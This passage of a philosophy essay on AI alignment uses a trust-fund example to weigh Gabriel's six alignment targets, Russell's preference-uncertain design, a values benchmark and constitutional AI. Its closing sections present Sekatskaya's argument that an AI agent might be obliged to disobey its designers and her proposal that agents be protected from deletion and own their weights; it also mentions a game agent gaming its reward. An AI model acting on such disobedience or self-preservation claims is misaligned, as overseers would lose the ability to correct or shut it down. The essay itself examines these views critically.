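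Now suppose the trust also benefits Tom's cousin Rosa, who needs a hip operation to walk comfortably, and has money for only one purchase. Rosa is stoical, and Tom wants the stamps more than she wants the operation. A trustee who went by strength of preference would buy the stamps. A trustee who went by urgency would pay for Tom's treatment if his pain were worse than Rosa's and he would accept treatment. Otherwise, this trustee would pay for Rosa's operation.

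Tom may rightly protest that the trustee was ready to spend the money on him, and that Rosa would have been no worse off if it had gone on stamps. But the trustee could have justified her loss to her by pointing to Tom's pain, and a gap in Tom's album doesn't justify it. If there were enough money to divide, Dworkin's idea of equal shares would have more appeal, and Tom could spend his share on stamps without defending his taste to anyone.

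*The diversity of objections to inequality* calls equal weight for comparable claims an important principle, but warns that it is too abstract to settle much by itself. It doesn't tell the trustee which claims are comparable. Nagel (1978), in *The justification of equality*, suggests that the trustee should look at the choice from Tom's point of view and then from Rosa's, without merging the two into a single view. In a related essay, Nagel imagines a parent choosing between a city, where a child with a painful handicap can get treatment, and a suburb, where his healthy brother would flourish. He thinks it is more urgent to help the first child even if the second would gain more. If the treatment would only slightly ease Tom's pain and the operation would let Rosa walk freely, Nagel's approach may still favour Tom, while the later Singer would favour Rosa. Many people will hesitate, and the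 answer probably depends on how much worse off Tom is and how small his gain would be.

Tom's wishes also have less authority once Rosa is involved. He may risk his own health, but he can't decide for her that his collection matters more than her hip. If Rosa thinks stamp collecting is childish and wants Tom to get nothing, the trustee should ignore that. Tom can give up his own claim, though. If he would benefit more from the treatment than Rosa would from the operation, but he understands this and asks the trustee to help her, the trustee has good reason to do so.

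## Whose values an artificial agent should serve

Suppose a computer program manages Tom's trust. It reads the doctor's report, pays bills and places orders. Tom tells it to spend the money on stamps. A human trustee could decide how to treat this request after Tom made it. The program's designers have to decide beforehand, and their decision will apply to everyone who uses it.

Researchers call the task of giving an artificial agent the right aims *alignment*. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical problem, how to give an agent any particular aims, and a normative problem, which aims to give it. He doubts that designers can solve the first and leave the second for later. Reinforcement learning, a common method, trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. This suits theories on which we should maximise something, such as the later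 Singer's. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for a theory like Nagel's, on which you may not twist a child's arm even to bring about a better result.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel lists six things that a system could follow. The table applies them to Tom, who wrongly believes that his illness is incurable.

| Target | What the system does | What it might do for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | What he tells it to do | Orders exactly what he typed, including any slip |
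| **Expressed intentions** | What he means it to do | Orders the stamps he has in mind |
| **Revealed preferences** | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Sees that he has always bought stamps, and buys more |
| **Informed preferences** | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Pays for the treatment, if he would want it on learning that it works |
| **Well-being** | What is objectively best for him | Pays for the treatment |
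| **Values** | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | Weighs his health against his right to decide |

An artificial agent that follows instructions literally can go badly wrong. When researchers trained a program to score points in a racing game, it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A program that acted on what people meant would avoid such mistakes, but it would also carry out their foolish or cruel intentions.

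An advantage of inferring preferences from behaviour is that a program can observe it. But people rarely face emergencies, so their past choices are weak evidence of what they would want in one. Gabriel also points out that people choose things that harm them, that they have preferences about how others should live, and that they come to want less when they have little. Relying on informed preferences corrects some of these errors, but someone with all the facts may still want to hurt people.

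A system that promoted well-being would not help anyone harm themselves. But even if stealing would benefit someone, that doesn't make it right for a machine to steal for them. Designers would also have to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether the interests of animals and future people count.

Gabriel prefers the sixth target partly because it lets designers combine the others. For example, a system could follow its user's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody else. But while the other five targets are each defined by some fact about Tom, "values" means whatever an individual or a society thinks the system ought to do, and a society might think the system should satisfy preferences. Choosing the sixth target therefore leaves most of the original question open, as Gabriel recognises when he asks who should select the principles.

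### Whether a designer needs to know if values are objective

Gabriel thinks the question of whether values exist has limited importance for aligning a machine, because designers can align it only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. It would be good if those beliefs were true. But even if there are no moral truths, shared moral beliefs help people cooperate, and a system that follows them is less likely to serve malicious ends.

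He adds that discovering the true moral theory wouldn't settle the matter, because reasonable people would still disagree about it and nobody could convince them all by argument. Anyone who built the theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on people who disagreed with it.

Designers have only beliefs to work with, just as a doctor can prescribe only what she believes will work. It still matters whether a drug works, which is why she reads new studies and changes her prescriptions. If there are moral truths, people's moral beliefs are likewise evidence that could be misleading, and designers have reason to build systems that help people discover their mistakes.

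A designer who agreed with Street might build much the same system, because on her view people can be wrong by the standards of their own values. The two designers would disagree about a society whose values were consistent but terrible. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, say that slavery would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it permissible. A machine that followed the beliefs of such a world would help run the slave trade. Gabriel wants to avoid such results, and says that designers may have to build in limits when a society widely supports oppressive practices. But if everyone supports such practices, he has to justify the limits by something other than what people believe.

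His argument about imposing values is more successful, and a realist can accept it. Maya's neighbour may be right that running would be good for her, but that doesn't entitle him to make her run. So the dispute over realism matters little to who may decide, but it does matter to whether a system should treat a society's present beliefs as final.

If natural selection distorted people's beliefs about value, as Street says realists must fear, a machine that learns from those beliefs will learn the distortions too. Dale and Saad discuss what such debunking arguments mean for the values of machines. A designer might try to remove the beliefs that evolution explains best, such as favouritism towards one's own group. But, as Kahane's objection to Singer suggests, a machine that discarded every belief with an evolutionary explanation might give no weight to agony. The designer therefore has to rely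 on her own moral judgments to decide which beliefs to keep. A machine that learned about morality from what people wrote cannot give her an unbiased opinion either, even though it never evolved.

### Serving what people prefer

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (not the Russell who reviewed the essays on Raz) thinks designers are wrong to give a machine a fixed objective. He compares them to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, describe his alternative, in which the machine should pursue its users' objectives while remaining uncertain what they are.

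Tom's program has a reason to ask before it acts, because it is uncertain what he prefers. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent probability to his really preferring the stamps, which would make buying them worth 10, and a 30 per cent probability to his regretting the purchase, which would be a loss of 20. If it buys them at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first and Tom's answer is reliable, it buys them only when he really prefers them, and the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Stuart Russell argues that, for similar reasons, a machine like this would let people switch it off.

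In this design, Tom's preferences determine what counts as success, and his words and actions are evidence of those preferences. The design is attractive because it leaves people in charge of their own lives. Programmers don't have to decide which lives are worth living, or whether Tom should care more about stamps than about comfort.

To learn from behaviour, however, a program needs some assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula that researchers most often use:

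*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

In this model, the probability that a person makes choice *c* rises with that choice's expected utility, E[*U*(*c*)]. *β* measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. If two options differ by one unit of utility and *β* is 1, she will pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the better one. A program can infer from her choices the utilities that would make them likely.

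The formula treats mistakes as random, but psychologists have found that many follow patterns. For example, people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A program could try to learn a person's mistakes along with her preferences, but then too many explanations fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people always choose what they *least* want. To rule it out, a designer has to assume something about what people are likely to want, so she can't infer their preferences from their behaviour alone.

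Choices also reflect things other than a person's values. Someone who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that her choices look the same either way. A website that relies on clicks will treat compulsive scrolling as a wish for more. Economists can exclude choices that people make under addiction or without full information. But Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a judgment about what is good for people, and that preferences don't supply this judgment. Harsanyi had the same difficulty with the compulsive hand-washer.

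Malice is a separate problem, since a cruel person may know exactly what he wants. Stuart Russell agrees that nobody should build a machine so loyal that it helps its owner harm others. If the machine has to serve many people, Russell needs a way to combine their preferences, and he faces the same difficulty as Harsanyi in justifying why spiteful ones should be excluded.

### Testing whether models learn values

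A program may learn the wrong lesson even from sensible choices. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to have been family doctors. An assistant might conclude that he wants to understand his treatment, or that he likes family doctors. When he needs a specialist, an assistant that drew the second conclusion could steer him away from the right doctor.

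The benchmark tests large language models for this mistake. It shows a model a series of choices that an imaginary user has made between two AI assistants. In one set, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally. It will predict the first if it has learned the value and the second if it has learned the style.

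The values came from Ross's list of duties and from a psychologist's list of values that people hold across many cultures. Each question followed 5, 20 or 40 examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models made by Google, OpenAI and Meta and collected more than 100,000 answers. The models followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The best model scored 40 per cent and the worst 23. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 per cent, and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33.

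The models mostly went by style, which was not obviously a mistake. In the examples, value and style always go together, so the examples don't show which one the user cared about. Someone who picks the formal assistant forty times may simply like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, and suggest that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw rate at which a model predicts it. In one of their checks, people predicted that choice 91 per cent of the time, but they knew which value the user held, so the result doesn't show how well people would do at the models' task.

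The poor results with explicit instructions are stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because those instructions specified which kind of pattern to look for. When given the name of a value, the models could usually identify the option that embodied it, so their difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later ones may do better.

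The benchmark's "deep values" are roughly what Frankfurt called second-order desires, the things a person wants to want. A model with a perfect score would have learned what its user endorses, and if the user were Gibbard's coherent Caligula, it would correctly predict that he would choose cruelty. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model infers a person's preferences from evidence, and it can't show whether those preferences are for anything good.

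### Responding to reasons

Wright and Sparks think machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting aims, as well as work out which aims people have, as Stuart Russell proposes. They think a machine that found brilliant ways to achieve something pointless wouldn't really be intelligent, even if people wanted the pointless thing. That may be only a dispute about the word "intelligent". Their examples in the other paper support the proposal better.

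One example is Ebenezer, who works constantly to get rich and neglects everything else, including his friends. His choices are consistent. Under Stuart Russell's design, a machine that confirmed that Ebenezer really prefers money would help him get more. Sparks and Wright contrast this with a design based on Aristotle, who thought that reasoning well requires good aims. That machine would take Ebenezer's true objective to be the amount of money that fits into a good life, and would try to help him get that amount.

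Another example is Sherlock, who believes he should stop taking a drug but keeps taking it, though nothing forces him to. A machine that looks only for consistent preferences could help him either quit or stop wanting to quit. Sparks and Wright consider the reply that the machine should go by what he wants to want. They object that if his only fault is inconsistency, he could cure it equally well by changing either desire. The Aristotelian machine has a reason to side with Sherlock's judgment, because it treats his weakness of will as a failure to do what he sees is best.

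A preference theorist can handle Sherlock's case more easily than this suggests, by following Sherlock's considered judgment, as Harsanyi would. Ebenezer's case is more important because he has no second thoughts to appeal to.

On this second approach, preferences are evidence of what is good for people. Sparks and Wright think they are especially good evidence, because only a courageous person fully understands what courage requires, and no machine can have human virtues. A machine could therefore never simply ignore what people do and believe. It would learn mainly from people in general, but this gives Ebenezer himself little protection, because his opinion is one piece of evidence among many and the machine may decide that greedy people are unreliable judges of what is good.

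They admit that this looks paternalistic, as a third example shows. Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. Aristotle thought that a good person enjoys acting well, so Carnegie's accounting software might try to improve his feelings about his donations, which many people would find intolerable.

Sparks and Wright reply that nobody wants a machine to help people do harm, and that a machine can't avoid harm without some idea of what is good for people. This is their best argument, because it applies to any system that ever refuses a request. But it doesn't require an idea as detailed as Aristotle's. They concede that Mill's principle might be enough. A machine following that principle would defer to people about their own lives, so Ebenezer would get his money, and it would refuse only to help people injure others.

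They also separate interpreting people's aims from helping with them. Ebenezer may have the final say about what his aims are but not about what a machine will do for him. This useful distinction resembles the one between forcing treatment on Tom and declining to buy him stamps. Yet a refusal can amount to control. If Ebenezer can spend his money only through one program, its refusal to help in effect forbids what he wants to do. A program that applied a trustee's peculiar views about stamps would also obstruct every collector who used it, whereas the trustee might obstruct only one beneficiary.

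### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that researchers rely too much on preferences, but they would have a machine meet the standards that suit its social role rather than work out what makes a life go well. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and systems with narrower jobs should follow the standards for those jobs.

They argue, in part, that a person's preferences are often too unsettled for an agent to aim at. Preferences change over time and from one situation to another, and people often form them only when they have to choose, by thinking about their reasons. Some values are also incommensurable, so a program that gave a number to each of the careers open to Raz's graduate would assume a ranking she doesn't have, and might then push her towards the career with the higher number.

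In Tom's case, the right response depends on the program's job. If it only places orders, it should confirm the details and buy the stamps. If it gives financial advice, it should remind him that the same money would pay for treatment. If it is a medical assistant, it should ask why he is refusing and tell him that doctors can cure him. None of these programs should secretly send the money to the hospital. Within the limits of each role, Tom's wishes have authority over what happens and are evidence of how to help him, but they need not be what makes the result good.

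This fits how people already treat those who act for them. We expect an accountant to be honest and careful with our money, but she doesn't need a theory of well-being. Different systems can also have different standards, so no single system has to serve the combined preferences of humanity.

The standards for a role can be bad. A lender's assistant might do exactly what the lending trade expects while talking poor customers into loans they can't repay. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system can do perfectly what its owners intend and still leave people worse off, because the owners' goals conflict with other people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that everyone with a stake, including the borrowers, must help negotiate the standards. That is a good answer, but it means the standards are legitimate because of how people agreed on them, not because of the role.

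### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel bases his own position on agreement. Since people disagree about value and nobody should impose their view on others, he thinks theorists should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI. He considers three ways, all starting from the idea that people are free and equal.

People might already agree on some principles for different reasons. Human rights are the most promising example. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights protect people from certain kinds of treatment, so they don't determine what else a machine should do. A survey of 84 written codes for AI found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed about what these words require. Companies had written more of the codes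 than any other group, and few came from Africa or from South and Central America.

Alternatively, we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want people to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. These are guesses about a hypothetical choice, and philosophers have long disagreed about what people would choose.

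The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. This can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank privacy, honesty and helpfulness as follows:

- The first group puts privacy above honesty and honesty above helpfulness.
- The second puts honesty above helpfulness and helpfulness above privacy.
- The third puts helpfulness above privacy and privacy above honesty.

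Two-thirds of a group may rank privacy above honesty, two-thirds honesty above helpfulness, and two-thirds helpfulness above privacy. Whichever principle comes first, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few conditions that seem mild. Discussion before a vote may help by changing people's rankings, but it can't guarantee agreement.

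On this fourth position, people's preferences and moral beliefs have authority because each person is entitled to a say in how a powerful technology will treat them, even if they are wrong about what is good. The argument is close to Nagel's view that a state must justify itself to the people it coerces, and it is the most convincing of the four on who should decide.

Gabriel's appeal to a fair process still relies on a claim about value, because someone who denies that people are equal will not think the process fair. Gabriel can reply that most people accept that they are equal, but a realist would say that this would be true even if most people didn't accept it. Some of those AI will affect also can't take part in the process. If no voter cared about dogs, a fair vote among people could produce a machine that ignored a dog in agony. Nagel would say that the dog's pain gives everyone a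 reason to help it, however the vote went.

### Learning from the reasons people give

Many developers already state their principles in ordinary language. The AI company Anthropic pioneered constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. A common aim is for a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Ashkinaze and colleagues compare these aims to Ross's duties, because each usually holds but they can conflict. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives the example of reviewing a friend's mediocre novel, where it is hard to be both entirely honest and a helpful friend. Edelman and colleagues complain that such documents lack an account of what a value is or how one value supports another, so developers have to keep amending them when vague principles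 fail in new situations.

Developers could write the list of principles themselves or draw it from the public. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an existing method that guesses principles from people's choices between pairs of AI replies. In one example of how such guesses can go wrong, a user describes a problem to a chatbot in nonsense words. One reply asks for the question again in English, and a longer one says politely that it doesn't know the two words. The person comparing them preferred the longer reply. We might guess that he liked the extra detail, but he explained that the other reply was snarky and dismissive.

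Their own method used a set of comparisons like this, together with the reasons people gave for their choices, and a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. A language model turned the statements from each source into principles, a program grouped similar ones, and the language model summarised the groups. The researchers then took the five highest-scoring principles from each source to make a list of ten. For comparison, they used the older method to produce another ten from the same choices without the reasons.

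Of 51 people who compared the two lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use and 10 preferred the old one. For governing AI across the United States, 40 preferred the new list, 10 preferred the old one and one was undecided. Forty-three rated the new list higher on moral grounding, and only two rated the old one higher. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, most measures showed no reliable difference, and the old method's principles scored slightly higher for fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a list as a whole and not just by its parts.

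The result doesn't show that asking for reasons made the difference, because the new list also drew on the general survey and the old one didn't. The survey may well have mattered more. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list. Fairness came up in 11.5 per cent of the survey answers but only 0.7 per cent of the reasons people gave for choosing a reply, and the gap for safety was similar. To find out what the reasons contributed, the researchers would need to compare lists made with and without them, keeping everything else the same.

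Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They counted harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on the new list and 37 per cent of those from the other. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

The study is useful evidence about which principles people will accept and how a list can change a model's behaviour, but it can't show whether the principles are true. It tested a method for getting beyond preferences by asking people which result they preferred, and 41 people out of 51 would have been just as pleased with a list that contained a mistake they shared. The finding about harmful suggestions shows that the new list made the model better only if we already agree that harming people is bad, which most of us believe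 for reasons other than this experiment.

### When a system disagrees with the people it serves

The four positions mostly treat the machine as something people build to serve them. Sekatskaya argues that this may stop being appropriate, because future systems could become agents that act on their own reasons. If moral realism is true, such an agent might discover moral truths, just as a machine can prove the same theorem as a mathematician. She concludes that if these truths conflicted with the values its designers gave it, the agent would be morally obliged to disobey them.

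She accepts that a machine might recognise an obligation and still not act on it. Her conclusion is most plausible when someone orders the machine to do something terrible. If Caligula told it to torture his prisoners, it ought to refuse, as a human servant should.

What the machine should do if it merely discovers that Tom is wrong about his stamps is much less clear, and depends on which objective view is true. If Raz and Darwall are right, the truths it discovers will include reasons to leave Tom's decisions to him, so an agent that followed them would explain his mistake and then let him decide. If the later Singer is right, the agent would have much less reason to avoid deceiving Tom for his own good. The danger of a machine that acts on objective values therefore comes partly from which view it accepts, and not only from its belief that some values are objective.

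Such a machine could also be wrong. If it announced a moral discovery that no human could follow, people could not tell it from an error in training. It seems reasonable to ask of the machine what Nagel asked of the Catholic, that it be able to give others the basis of its belief before it overrides them. This requirement would sometimes prevent a machine from acting on a truth that people were too stubborn to accept, but that seems better than trusting it blindly.

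Sekatskaya's own proposal, which she calls a synthetic social contract, doesn't rely on realism. The law would protect digital agents from deletion and let them own the computing resources they need and their *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In return, they would obey the law, pay taxes and be accountable for their actions. She thinks both sides would benefit. People would gain from the agents' work, the agents would depend on people to keep the power stations running, and no agent could easily seize control while the others had reason to stop it.

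These are the kind of reasons Williams recognised, because they appeal to what each side already wants. They also have the weakness he accepted in the case of the callous man. An agent that no longer needed people, and had nothing to fear from other agents, would lose its reason to keep the bargain. Sekatskaya hopes that by then it would have made humane values its own and would choose to keep them, as a parent would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about babies. People would then be safe because the agent cared about them, not because of the contract.

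An agent's wanting something does not show that others owe it to the agent. Even if a program sought more computing power as single-mindedly as Scanlon's man seeks his monument, people would still have to ask what losing that power would mean for the program. Sekatskaya deliberately leaves open whether any machine is conscious. A preference-based account might count the program's wants even if it is not conscious, while the later Singer would count them only if the program could feel pleasure or pain.

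If the program that manages Tom's money turned out to be an agent with rights, it could refuse to keep working for him, as a human trustee can resign. But it would have no more right than a human trustee to withhold his money or have doctors treat him by force.
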